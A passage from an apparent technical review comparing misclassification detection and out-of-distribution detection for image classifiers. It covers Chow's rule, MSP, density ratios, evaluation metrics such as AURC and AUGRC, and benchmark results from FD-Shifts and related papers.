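and no other answer has a lower chance of error. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral to a person cost $c$. Answering costs $r(x)$ on average, so the cheapest policy is to refer the picture when $r(x)$ is greater than $c$ and to answer otherwise. This is Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces both the cost model and its solution to a paper that Chow published in 1970.

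With two classes and a referral cost of 0.2, the system answers if one class has a probability of at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability reaches this threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The same ranking is best if the system must answer a fixed share of the pictures. If it answered a picture with a 30% chance of error and referred one with a 10% chance, swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors without changing the coverage. If the system answers the pictures with the lowest $r(x)$, no swap can lower the expected number of errors. Since $r(x)$ is one minus the largest class probability, a threshold on MSP is the optimal error detector if the network's probabilities are the true ones.

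That condition is demanding. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, prove that MSP gives the lowest possible error rate at every coverage if, for each input, it equals the true probability that the prediction is correct. Ordinary calibration is not enough because it holds only on average. The per-input condition is sufficient but not necessary, since only the order of the scores matters.

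Tran and colleagues think that networks rarely meet this condition. They tested a leading model on questions about videos with sound, and it answered more than 77% correctly. When they used MSP to decide which questions it should answer, it could answer only about 14% of them while keeping wrong answers to no more than 1% of those it gave. Some of that shortfall may come from questions that are ambiguous for any model.

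### The best score for unfamiliar inputs

For OOD detection, let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of input $x$ under the familiar source, meaning roughly how often that source produces inputs like $x$, and let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be its density under the unfamiliar source. The best score is then the ratio

$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Rejecting the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most OOD inputs for any given share of familiar inputs rejected. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses.

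The class $y$ doesn't appear in this density ratio. If someone relabelled a dataset of handwritten digits as "odd" and "even", $r(x)$ would fall to almost zero for a scrawl that could be a 3 or a 5, because both are odd. The density ratio would stay the same, because the pictures wouldn't have changed.

### Inputs on which the two scores disagree

Some handwritten digits fall halfway between a 4 and a 9. People write such digits, so the training data contain plenty of them and the density ratio is low. If half are meant as 4s and half as 9s, the chance of error is 50% whichever label the classifier picks. An ideal OOD detector would accept such a digit, although an ideal error detector would send it to a person. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the reverse mistake, in which a detector treats uncertainty as a sign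 that an input is OOD.

Now suppose the classifier is trained on digits without any 9s, then shown a picture that is a 9 with probability 90% and a 4 with probability 10%. Among the digits it was trained on, only 4 is possible, so the true probability of "4", given that the picture shows a familiar digit, is 100%. MSP is 1 and $r(x)$ is 0, but the answer "4" is wrong 90% of the time. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that decisions based on MSP can be arbitrarily bad on new classes for this reason, even when the probabilities of the familiar classes are known exactly.

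Franc and colleagues describe a simpler example where every input is a point on a line. Three familiar classes centre on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3. One can calculate both scores at any point from the densities they give. At 0, midway between two classes, the chance of error is 51% and the density ratio is almost zero. At 3, the chance of error is only 9% but the ratio is about 5. The two scores would therefore reject different parts of the line.

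Scores computed from real networks can disagree in the same way. Franc and colleagues compared several of them on handwritten digits, with the printed letters of notMNIST as the unfamiliar inputs. ViM, which combines a network's internal features with its logits, had an OOD AUROC of 98.3%, against 93.6% for MSP. But when the thresholds were set to accept at least 80% of the digits, the network misclassified about one in 500 of the digits accepted with ViM, compared with one in 7,000 with MSP. These rates come from only a handful of errors, so their ratio is rough.

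A score can improve OOD detection without missing more errors. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar source, a score based on the distance to the nearest training pictures in the network's features did better than MSP at OOD detection (89.6% against 87.1%) and left slightly fewer errors among the accepted CIFAR-10 pictures (0.67% against 0.68%).

### Combining the two scores

If every OOD input belongs to a new class, one can combine both scores into the chance that an answer is wrong for any reason. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs in the stream, and let $k = \pi/(1-\pi)$. Inputs like $x$ come from the familiar source in proportion to $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a fraction $r(x)$ of those answers is wrong. They come from the unfamiliar source in proportion to $\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and all of those answers are wrong. The chance of failure is therefore

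$$F(x) = \frac{r(x) + k\,g(x)}{1 + k\,g(x)}$$

Thresholding $F(x)$ applies Chow's rule to failures of every kind. The table gives $F(x)$ for four pictures shown to a digit classifier when 1% of the stream is OOD. The values of $r$ and $g$ are invented for illustration.

| Picture | Chance of error if familiar, $r$ | Density ratio, $g$ | Chance of failure, $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
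| A digit halfway between 4 and 9 | 50% | 0.05 | 50% |
| An oddly drawn 1 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| A printed letter I, shaped like a 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 91% |

An OOD detector would flag the oddly drawn 1 before the ambiguous digit, even though the ambiguous digit is five times as likely to be mislabeled. OOD inputs are rare here, so an otherwise unambiguous picture reaches a 50% chance of failure only when its density ratio reaches 99.

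Franc et al. and Narasimhan et al. both derive a more general rule that lets the user set how much worse it is to accept an OOD input than a misclassified one. The best score is $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, where the weight $\mu$ depends on that choice and on the share of OOD inputs. Setting $\mu$ to zero gives Chow's rule, and letting it grow without limit gives the density ratio.

Li and colleagues argue that a single score can hardly accept correct answers while rejecting both misclassifications and OOD inputs, so they use two scores, each with its own threshold. In theory the single score $F(x)$ is enough, but in practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ or $\mu$ in advance, so it makes sense to estimate the two parts separately. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but only marginally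 when they were similar.

### Two ideal detectors compared

Two imaginary detectors illustrate how much the choice of test could matter. Both work with a classifier that is right on 95% of familiar inputs, and the test contains equal numbers of familiar and new-class inputs. The unfamiliarity detector scores every familiar input 1 and every new-class input 0. The failure detector scores every correct prediction 1 and every failure 0, where a failure is either a misclassified familiar input or any answer about a new class.

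| Measure | Unfamiliarity detector | Failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| OOD AUROC | 100% | 97.5% |
| OOD AUROC if the classifier errs on 20.7% of familiar inputs | 100% | 90% |
| Error AUROC | 50% | 100% |
| Failures caught among 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD | 100 of 595 | 595 of 595 |

The unfamiliarity detector gives correct predictions and misclassifications the same score, so its error AUROC is 50%, no better than chance. The failure detector gives misclassified familiar inputs the same score as OOD inputs, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Its OOD AUROC is therefore 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%. The next row uses 20.7%, the error rate of a CIFAR-100 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained. With that classifier, a perfect failure detector would have an OOD AUROC of only 90%.

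A loss of 2.5 points is large enough to change which method looks better. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet was also about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, and ODIN beat MSP by only 0.8 points when the unfamiliar inputs came from CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and Gimpel left misclassified inputs out of their OOD test. If we did the same here, both detectors would get 100%, and we still couldn't tell from the test which one catches errors.

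In the last row of the table, only 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, all from new classes, and the classifier gets 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs wrong. The unfamiliarity detector removes the 100 OOD inputs but leaves all 495 misclassifications, so the failure rate falls only from 5.95% to 5%. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, as in many benchmarks, the same detector would catch 5,000 of 5,250 failures, or 95%. With this classifier, OOD inputs cause most of the failures only when they make up more than about 4.8% of all inputs.

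Nobody could build this failure detector, because no score can separate two identical scrawls when only one was meant as a 4. Suppose that all of the classifier's errors come from pictures like these, on which it has an even chance of being right. Such pictures would then make up a tenth of the familiar data. Even a score based on the true probabilities would have an error AUROC of 97.4%, since it can't separate the correct guesses on these pictures from the wrong ones.

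*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses three AUROCs that would distinguish the unfamiliarity detector from the failure detector. The first compares correctly classified familiar inputs with OOD inputs, and both detectors would get 100%. The second compares misclassified familiar inputs with OOD inputs, and the unfamiliarity detector would get 100% and the failure detector 50%. The third compares correct predictions with misclassifications, and the unfamiliarity detector would get 50% and the failure detector 100%.

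Krumpl and colleagues want an OOD detector to do well on both of the first two measures, because its scores then reflect a shift in the data and not just whether the classifier is correct. But a high value on the second measure doesn't help someone who wants to catch errors, because misclassified pictures then score well above the OOD ones, and a threshold that separates familiar from OOD inputs lets the errors through.

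The failure detector's OOD AUROC also depends on the classifier. If the error rate is $e$, this AUROC equals $1 - e/2$, so a more accurate classifier raises it without improving detection. This may partly explain why several earlier studies found that accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection, but it can't be the whole explanation. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their ImageNet training. Averaged over 21 scores, the OOD AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the ordinary version, and declined slightly beyond that.

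### When an unfamiliar input gets the right answer

In the comparison above, every OOD input belonged to a new class, so rejecting it was always right. Under covariate shift, rejection can be wrong, because the input still belongs to a known class and the classifier may label it correctly. Jaeger and colleagues say that OOD research tests only new classes, but Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on product reviews, weblogs and noisy speech are exceptions, because predictions on those inputs could still be right. Jaeger and colleagues also object to the usual name "near OOD" for new classes that resemble the training data. They argue that a blurred picture of a known class is nearer still, and such pictures probably matter more in practice.

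Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the classifier gets 920 of the first 1,000 new scans right. If these scans are labeled OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects them all, which prevents 80 errors but also discards 920 correct answers. If they are labeled in-distribution, a perfect detector accepts them all, including the 80 errors. Under either labeling, the detector can be perfect without separating the 80 misclassified scans, which a doctor should look at, from the other 920.

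A detector that did find exactly those scans would look almost useless in the OOD test. Let $a_{\text{in}}$ be the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs and $a_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on the shifted ones. Counting ties as half, the failure detector's OOD AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

For new classes, $a_{\text{out}}$ is zero, which gives the 97.5% in the table. For the new scanner, with accuracies of 95% and 92%, the OOD AUROC is 51.5%, barely above chance. A perfect failure detector's OOD AUROC therefore depends only on how much accuracy the classifier loses under the shift, and it is lower when that loss is smaller.

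There is still a good argument for considering unfamiliarity here. Chow's rule needs the true class probabilities, and a network has only estimates learned from the old scanner's pictures. On the new scans those estimates may be badly wrong, and MSP may be high for an unreliable prediction. Evidence that a picture is unusual would then be a reason to discount the network's confidence, even though it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. How much this evidence adds to MSP depends on how often the network is confidently wrong on changed pictures, which can't be measured without error labels.

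## How should a detector meant to catch errors be scored?

Error AUROC is a fair way to compare scores as long as they all come from one fixed classifier. But many methods also change the classifier, so each has a different set of errors to detect. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method can even improve its error AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

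Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and its score has an error AUROC of 0.85. A new training method makes it mislabel ten more pictures, picked at random from the 90, and give those ten the lowest scores. Every correct prediction now scores higher than the new errors, so the error AUROC rises to about 0.925, the average of 0.85 and 1, while accuracy falls to 80%. A user who rejects all ten new errors still has the ten old ones and ten fewer correct answers than before.

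The AUPR for errors has the same flaw. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the network still makes many mistakes.

This flaw affects real comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had a better error AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and error AUROC gives no credit for errors that a method prevents. Researchers can report accuracy alongside AUROC, but readers then have to decide how much accuracy a gain in AUROC is worth.

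### Risk and coverage

Researchers who study selective classification, in which a classifier can decline to answer, use a measure that combines accuracy and ranking. At a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted inputs}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{accepted inputs}}$$

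Lowering the threshold raises coverage from 0 to 1 and traces the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. For example, suppose five predictions, ordered from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
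| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.16 |

The AURC here is 0.197. Putting both errors last would lower it to 0.13, and a random order would average 0.4, the classifier's error rate.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors, because the system has to accept them at full coverage. With accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking has no risk up to a coverage of $a$, and a risk of $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. On a large test set, the lowest possible AURC is therefore

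$$\text{AURC}^* = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

Even if a detector ranks every correct answer above every error, its AURC is 0.0013 for a classifier that is 95% accurate and 0.0215 for one that is 80% accurate. In the example with 100 pictures, the new training method improves the error AUROC but worsens the AURC, because errors make up a larger share of the accepted answers. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC as the main measure for failure detection.

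Some researchers subtract the lowest possible AURC and report the excess AURC, hoping to isolate the quality of the ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* shows that part of this excess comes from sources other than a badly chosen score, such as inputs that are ambiguous for any model and chance variation in a finite test set. The excess still depends on the classifier's accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of ranking quality.

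The AURC score also depends on how it is calculated. Jaeger and colleagues found that one earlier program for computing AURC put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Ties are common with MSP because computers round probabilities very close to 1 up to exactly 1. For an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the AURC of MSP was 0.0035 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.0010 with 64-bit numbers. The 32-bit format made MSP look more than three times as bad, even though the classifier's answers were the same.

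### Counting accepted errors among all inputs

Three of the researchers who had recommended AURC later helped write a critique of it, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that selective risk is the right quantity at one chosen threshold but should not be averaged over many. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong, while someone comparing methods wants to know what fraction of all inputs, accepted or not, lead to undetected errors.

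The average gives a few confident errors enormous weight. If the error with the $t$-th highest score among $N$ predictions is accepted, it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk whenever the system accepts $k \ge t$ predictions. Its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to the AURC, while one in 500th place adds 0.0007. Moving an error from first place to second lowers the AURC by 0.001, more than correcting an error in 500th place would.

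Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs. Its average over all coverages is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. In the example with five predictions, the generalised risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the AUGRC is 0.16. In the AUGRC, an error in place $t$ contributes $(N-t+1)/N^2$, which falls by $1/N^2$ with each step down the ranking.

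On a large test set, the AUGRC is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and also outscores a second randomly chosen one. It depends only on accuracy $a$ and the error AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Improving either while holding the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC, which is not true of AURC. (For the five predictions this formula gives 0.12, because it treats the curve as continuous. The difference disappears in a test set with thousands of inputs.)

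The two measures rank two methods differently when one method makes a few very confident errors and the other makes more errors with moderate confidence.

| | Places of the errors | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| Score B | 5, 6, 8 | 0.62 | 0.183 | 0.14 |

Score B does much better than score A on AURC because of the single error at the top of score A's ranking, but score A does slightly better on AUGRC and error AUROC.

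Traub and colleagues found a case like this on CIFAR-10. They compared the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout predictions with a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to output a measure of uncertainty with each answer. Deep Gamblers had better accuracy and error AUROC but worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors accounted for most of the harm to its AURC, because they were among its most confident predictions. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

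Switching from AURC to AUGRC moved Deep Gamblers from eighth to third among 13 scores on CIFAR-10 and changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

### Adding unfamiliar inputs

Both measures need only an error label for each prediction. Every new-class input counts as an error, so the measures can include OOD inputs without an outlier label.

In their test on new classes, however, Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar inputs that the classifier got wrong. The usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting these errors, which they want to avoid, but counting the errors as failures would shift attention away from the new classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's published image results also left out these inputs. Jaeger and colleagues still report AURC for this test, so accuracy affects the score: a less accurate classifier leaves fewer correct predictions, and new-class inputs then make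 up more of the test.

AURC results are easy to misread because they depend on how many unfamiliar pictures are in the test. In one study, a CIFAR-10 classifier using MSP had an AURC of 0.429 when the unfamiliar pictures came from SVHN and 0.198 when they came from TinyImageNet. SVHN supplied 26,032 pictures and TinyImageNet 10,000, and each test also included about 8,500 CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. By the formula for $\text{AURC}^*$, a perfect detector would get 0.409 and 0.183, so nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from the number of unfamiliar pictures.

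In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose that a detector should accept every input the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest. It should therefore accept a correctly labelled sketch of a dog even if the training data contained only photographs, and reject a mislabelled photograph from the same source as the training data. They call this definition "model-specific" because whether a picture should be accepted depends on the classifier.

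Under this definition, whether a detector should reject an input with covariate shift depends on whether the classifier mislabels it. Researchers who want to reject every shifted input, or accept every one, are in effect assuming that the classifier gets them all wrong or all right. Averly and Chao show that neither assumption holds. On ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the pictures correctly. A version trained with CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, labelled 60.6% correctly.

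When Averly and Chao set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed, MSP accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R pictures with the first network and 92.3% with the second. Detection got much worse if the detector is supposed to reject all shifted inputs. But the second network also gave many more right answers, and a useful system should keep those.

Averly and Chao report separate results for misclassified familiar inputs, shifted inputs and new classes, since no one score was best on all three. They set the threshold so that 95% of the *correctly classified* familiar pictures pass, instead of the usual 95% of all familiar pictures. With a ResNet-50, this reduced the share of new-class pictures accepted for each of the five scores they tested. MSP improved the most, to roughly the level of the newer scores, which fits the earlier explanation that the usual rule puts MSP at a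 disadvantage.

For shifted inputs they use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They found that more accurate classifiers generally had higher F1 scores, and concluded that better generalisation also makes errors easier to detect. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a system that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to its accuracy. On ImageNet-R, this gives an F1 of 0.53 for the first network and 0.75 for the second. F1 can therefore rise with accuracy even if the detector gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

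### Scoring both kinds of failure at once

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026), Li and colleagues test familiar and new-class inputs together, including the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their system accepts an input only if its OOD score and its misclassification score are each above their threshold. They propose two "double scoring" (DS) measures.

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified, so it can never exceed the classifier's accuracy. With a classifier that is 77.32% accurate, even a perfect detector would have a DS-F1 of only 87.2%.

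DS-AURC extends AURC to two thresholds. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. The risk at a pair of thresholds is

$$\frac{\text{accepted misclassifications} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk. It then averages these lowest risks over all coverages.

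Li and colleagues prove that two scores never do worse than one on either measure. This follows from the definitions, because one can always set the second threshold so low that everything passes. The comparison is also optimistic, since the thresholds are the best ones for the test data. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its existence.

The table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for MSP alone and for MSP combined with four other scores. "Near" sources resemble the training data, and "far" sources are very different from it. The CIFAR-100 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet classifier is a DeiT-B transformer.

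| Score added to MSP | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| ODIN | 199.8 | 330.5 | 239.5 | 97.2 |
| Gram (correlations between internal features) | 201.1 | 313.1 | 240.9 | 97.4 |
| Distance to the nearest training pictures | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the known classes | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |

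On far sources, the best addition lowered DS-AURC by 15% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet. On near sources, the reductions were about 3% and 6%. DS-F1 changed less. For CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.4% to at most 67.7% on near sources, and from 57.0% to 59.2% on far ones.

A score that performs poorly alone can still help when combined with another. On CIFAR-100 with far sources, Gram alone had an AURC of 548.6, much worse than MSP's 368.1, but combining the two gave the best result in that setting. On ImageNet, adding Gram barely helped. ODIN alone had an AURC of 192.3 on ImageNet with far sources, about twice MSP's 98.2, and adding it to MSP improved the result only slightly.

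The near and far columns aren't comparable with each other. For CIFAR-100, MSP's OOD AUROC was almost the same on near and far sources (80.8% and 79.3%), but its DS-AURC was much higher on the far sources. This is probably because the far sources contain more images, as with SVHN and TinyImageNet above.

In Li and colleagues' tests on near sources, using ViM to detect OOD inputs and MSP to detect misclassifications gave a DS-F1 of 67.5%, but swapping their roles gave 47.3%. By the paper's own definition, the roles shouldn't matter, because an input has to pass both thresholds. The difference must therefore come from how Li and colleagues computed the scores or searched for thresholds. They instead take it as a sign that OOD scores are poor at ranking familiar inputs.

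Li and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, which mixes and distorts training pictures, favours network weights that still work well when changed slightly, and averages the weights during training. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, DS-AURC fell from 202.4 to 173.5 on near sources and from 367.6 to 314.0 on far ones.

For near sources, better training therefore helped much more than adding any second score to the ordinary network, and for far sources it helped about as much as adding the best one. Some of this gain comes from having fewer errors to detect. SURE+ also had the best accuracy with a large fine-tuned ImageNet model, but not always the best DS-AURC. On near sources, the best (lowest) DS-AURC was 139.8, from a network trained only with PixMix, one of the image-mixing methods SURE+ builds on.

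### What averages hide

An average over all coverages includes thresholds that nobody would use. A clinic that can review only a tenth of its scans doesn't need to know how a detector performs when it rejects nine tenths of them. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range of coverages if it is known.

The penalties for the two mistakes determine that range. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and $c$ to a referral, so the average penalty per input is the generalised risk plus $c$ times the share of inputs rejected. Suppose the thresholds for scores A and B above are chosen to minimise this average at each value of $c$. When $c$ is 0.1, the average penalty per picture is 0.10 for score A and 0.06 for score B. When $c$ is 0.5, it is 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. The two scores are equal when $c$ is 0.25. Neither AURC nor AUGRC can determine which score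 is better for a user who hasn't decided the penalty for a referral.

The share of OOD inputs can reverse a comparison in the same way. Two detectors might each accept 90% of familiar inputs, including some that the classifier gets wrong. These accepted errors make up 1% of familiar inputs for the first detector and 3% for the second, but the first accepts 60% of new-class inputs and the second accepts 30%.

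| Share of new-class inputs | Error rate among accepted answers, first detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 41% | 28% |

The second detector would score better on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but the first would make about half as many errors in a hospital where new classes are rare. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting results for several proportions of unfamiliar pictures, or by reporting the two acceptance rates separately so that users can calculate the result for their own setting.

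A user also has to choose a threshold, usually without examples of the OOD inputs to come. DeVries and Taylor chose it using the classifier's own mistakes. Another option is to set a required accuracy first. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) checks that, among predictions with an estimated probability of at least, say, 95%, at least 95% are right within every predicted class and every true class. The best method is the one that passes this check and rejects the fewest inputs. Checking each class matters because a system that accepts 980 healthy scans and 20 scans with tumours, and calls them all healthy, is right 98% of the time.

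Jaeger and colleagues tested a procedure with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a maximum risk and a tolerated chance of exceeding it, and an algorithm uses labelled validation images to find the threshold with the highest coverage that meets both conditions. They applied it to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a maximum risk of 15%. The guarantee held on new images from the same source but began to fail as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily.

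New classes break such a guarantee as well. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of familiar inputs, with an error rate of 5% among those accepted. If 5% of all inputs then come from new classes and the threshold accepts half of them, the error rate among accepted inputs rises to 7.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much a badly matched threshold can lower F1. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct, an OOD score that limits unusually large internal features, using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar source. They then tested those thresholds with MNIST as the unfamiliar source. Combining the two scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.9% for the better single score. The best thresholds for MNIST would have raised the combined F1 to 31.9%, a gain about five times as large as the gain from adding the second score.

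## How well do these methods catch errors?

DeVries and Taylor gave no numbers for how well their confidence head detects misclassifications. Jaeger and colleagues measured this in 2022 with FD-Shifts, a benchmark published with their critique of OOD testing. FD-Shifts tests how well each method detects the classifier's errors, mainly using AURC, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all coverage levels.

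The benchmark uses six training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three from robustness research that are closer to real uses. Those three are iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain a tumour).

Each classifier was tested on images from the same source as its training data, then on shifted images. The tests for covariate shift used CIFAR images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths. For other datasets, they used varieties of the known classes that were missing from the training data, such as tissue from another hospital. The tests for new-class shift used classes held out of training or images from another dataset.

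The benchmark includes retrained versions of three methods that learn a confidence score: DeVries and Taylor's head, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers. On a given dataset, every method used the same type of network and nearly the same training recipe, and most results are averages over five runs. The benchmark doesn't include ODIN or Lee and colleagues' training method. The most similar score to ODIN's that it does include is the largest logit, because at a high temperature ODIN ranks pictures by the largest logit minus the mean logit.

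### The confidence head against MSP

The table gives results on ordinary test pictures. Accuracy and error AUROC are percentages, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000, with lower values better.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, network with head | Error AUROC, MSP | Error AUROC, head | AURC, MSP | AURC, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 5.62 | 5.22 |
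| SVHN | 96.1 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 87.4 | 4.85 | 7.27 |
| BREEDS | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 91.0 | 8.19 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 94.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 10.1 | 33.8 |
| iWildCam | 76.2 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 62.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 70.2 | 91.3 |

The head had a better AURC than MSP only on CIFAR-10, where the two scores ranked predictions equally well. The improvement came from the classifier, which made slightly fewer errors when trained with the head.

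On iWildCam the two classifiers were about equally accurate, so the head's worse AURC comes from a worse ranking. Averaged over all coverages, 9.6% of the accepted answers were wrong with the head and 6.2% with MSP. On CAMELYON both accuracy and ranking were worse with the head, although results there vary so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs.

The head also did worse than MSP in all six tests with covariate shift. On tissue from a new hospital, its AURC was 282, against 143 for MSP.

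The head kept its advantage at OOD detection when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. It separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 97.8%, against 95.8% for MSP. This advantage didn't extend to detecting errors, where the two scores tied, or to networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. For those networks, the AUROC on the same test with house numbers was 74.8% for the head and 88.4% for MSP.

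A bad result in a retest can come from a faulty reimplementation, so the researchers addressed this in an appendix. For the head, their only substantial change was to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over time. On CIFAR-10, the new schedule hurt OOD detection only when the unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, with an AUROC of 96.5% instead of the published 97.0%. They also trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 200, which made no difference.

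The appendix is good evidence that the researchers built the head correctly, but it checks only OOD detection on CIFAR-10. There was no published error-detection result to reproduce. The researchers tuned a setting of Deep Gamblers separately for each dataset but describe no such search for the head's hint budget. DeVries and Taylor had warned that noisier datasets may need a larger budget, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap on iWildCam or CIFAR-100.

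### Other learned scores

ConfidNet, whose head estimates the true class's probability, had mixed results. It halved MSP's AURC on CAMELYON, from 10.1 to 5.0, with equally accurate classifiers, but more than doubled MSP's AURC on iWildCam, from 62.3 to 143. The iWildCam head trained for only eight passes through the data, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10, but the successful CAMELYON head trained for four, so short training alone doesn't explain the failure.

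On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's AURC of 72.7 is slightly worse than MSP's 70.2, but the two were measured on different networks. Jaeger and colleagues chose separately for each method whether to train with dropout. MSP's network trained without dropout and was 75.1% accurate, while ConfidNet's trained with it and was 73.3% accurate. In the same paper, MSP has an AURC of 77.4 on a network that was also 73.3% accurate. So ConfidNet probably ranked predictions better than MSP on the same classifier, as Corbière and colleagues had reported, but a user would still have been better off with MSP and the more accurate network. DeVries and Taylor's head has an AURC of 91.3, which is worse than MSP's on either network.

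Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the probabilities over 50 runs of a network, had a better AURC than ordinary MSP on all six datasets and than ConfidNet on both CIFAR datasets. But it takes 50 times as much computation and still uses the largest probability as its score.

The researchers concluded from these results that no method from the literature beat MSP across a realistic range of failures. A learned score can still win clearly on a particular dataset, as the CAMELYON result shows. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that a 2023 medical imaging benchmark by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger reached the same overall conclusion as the researchers.

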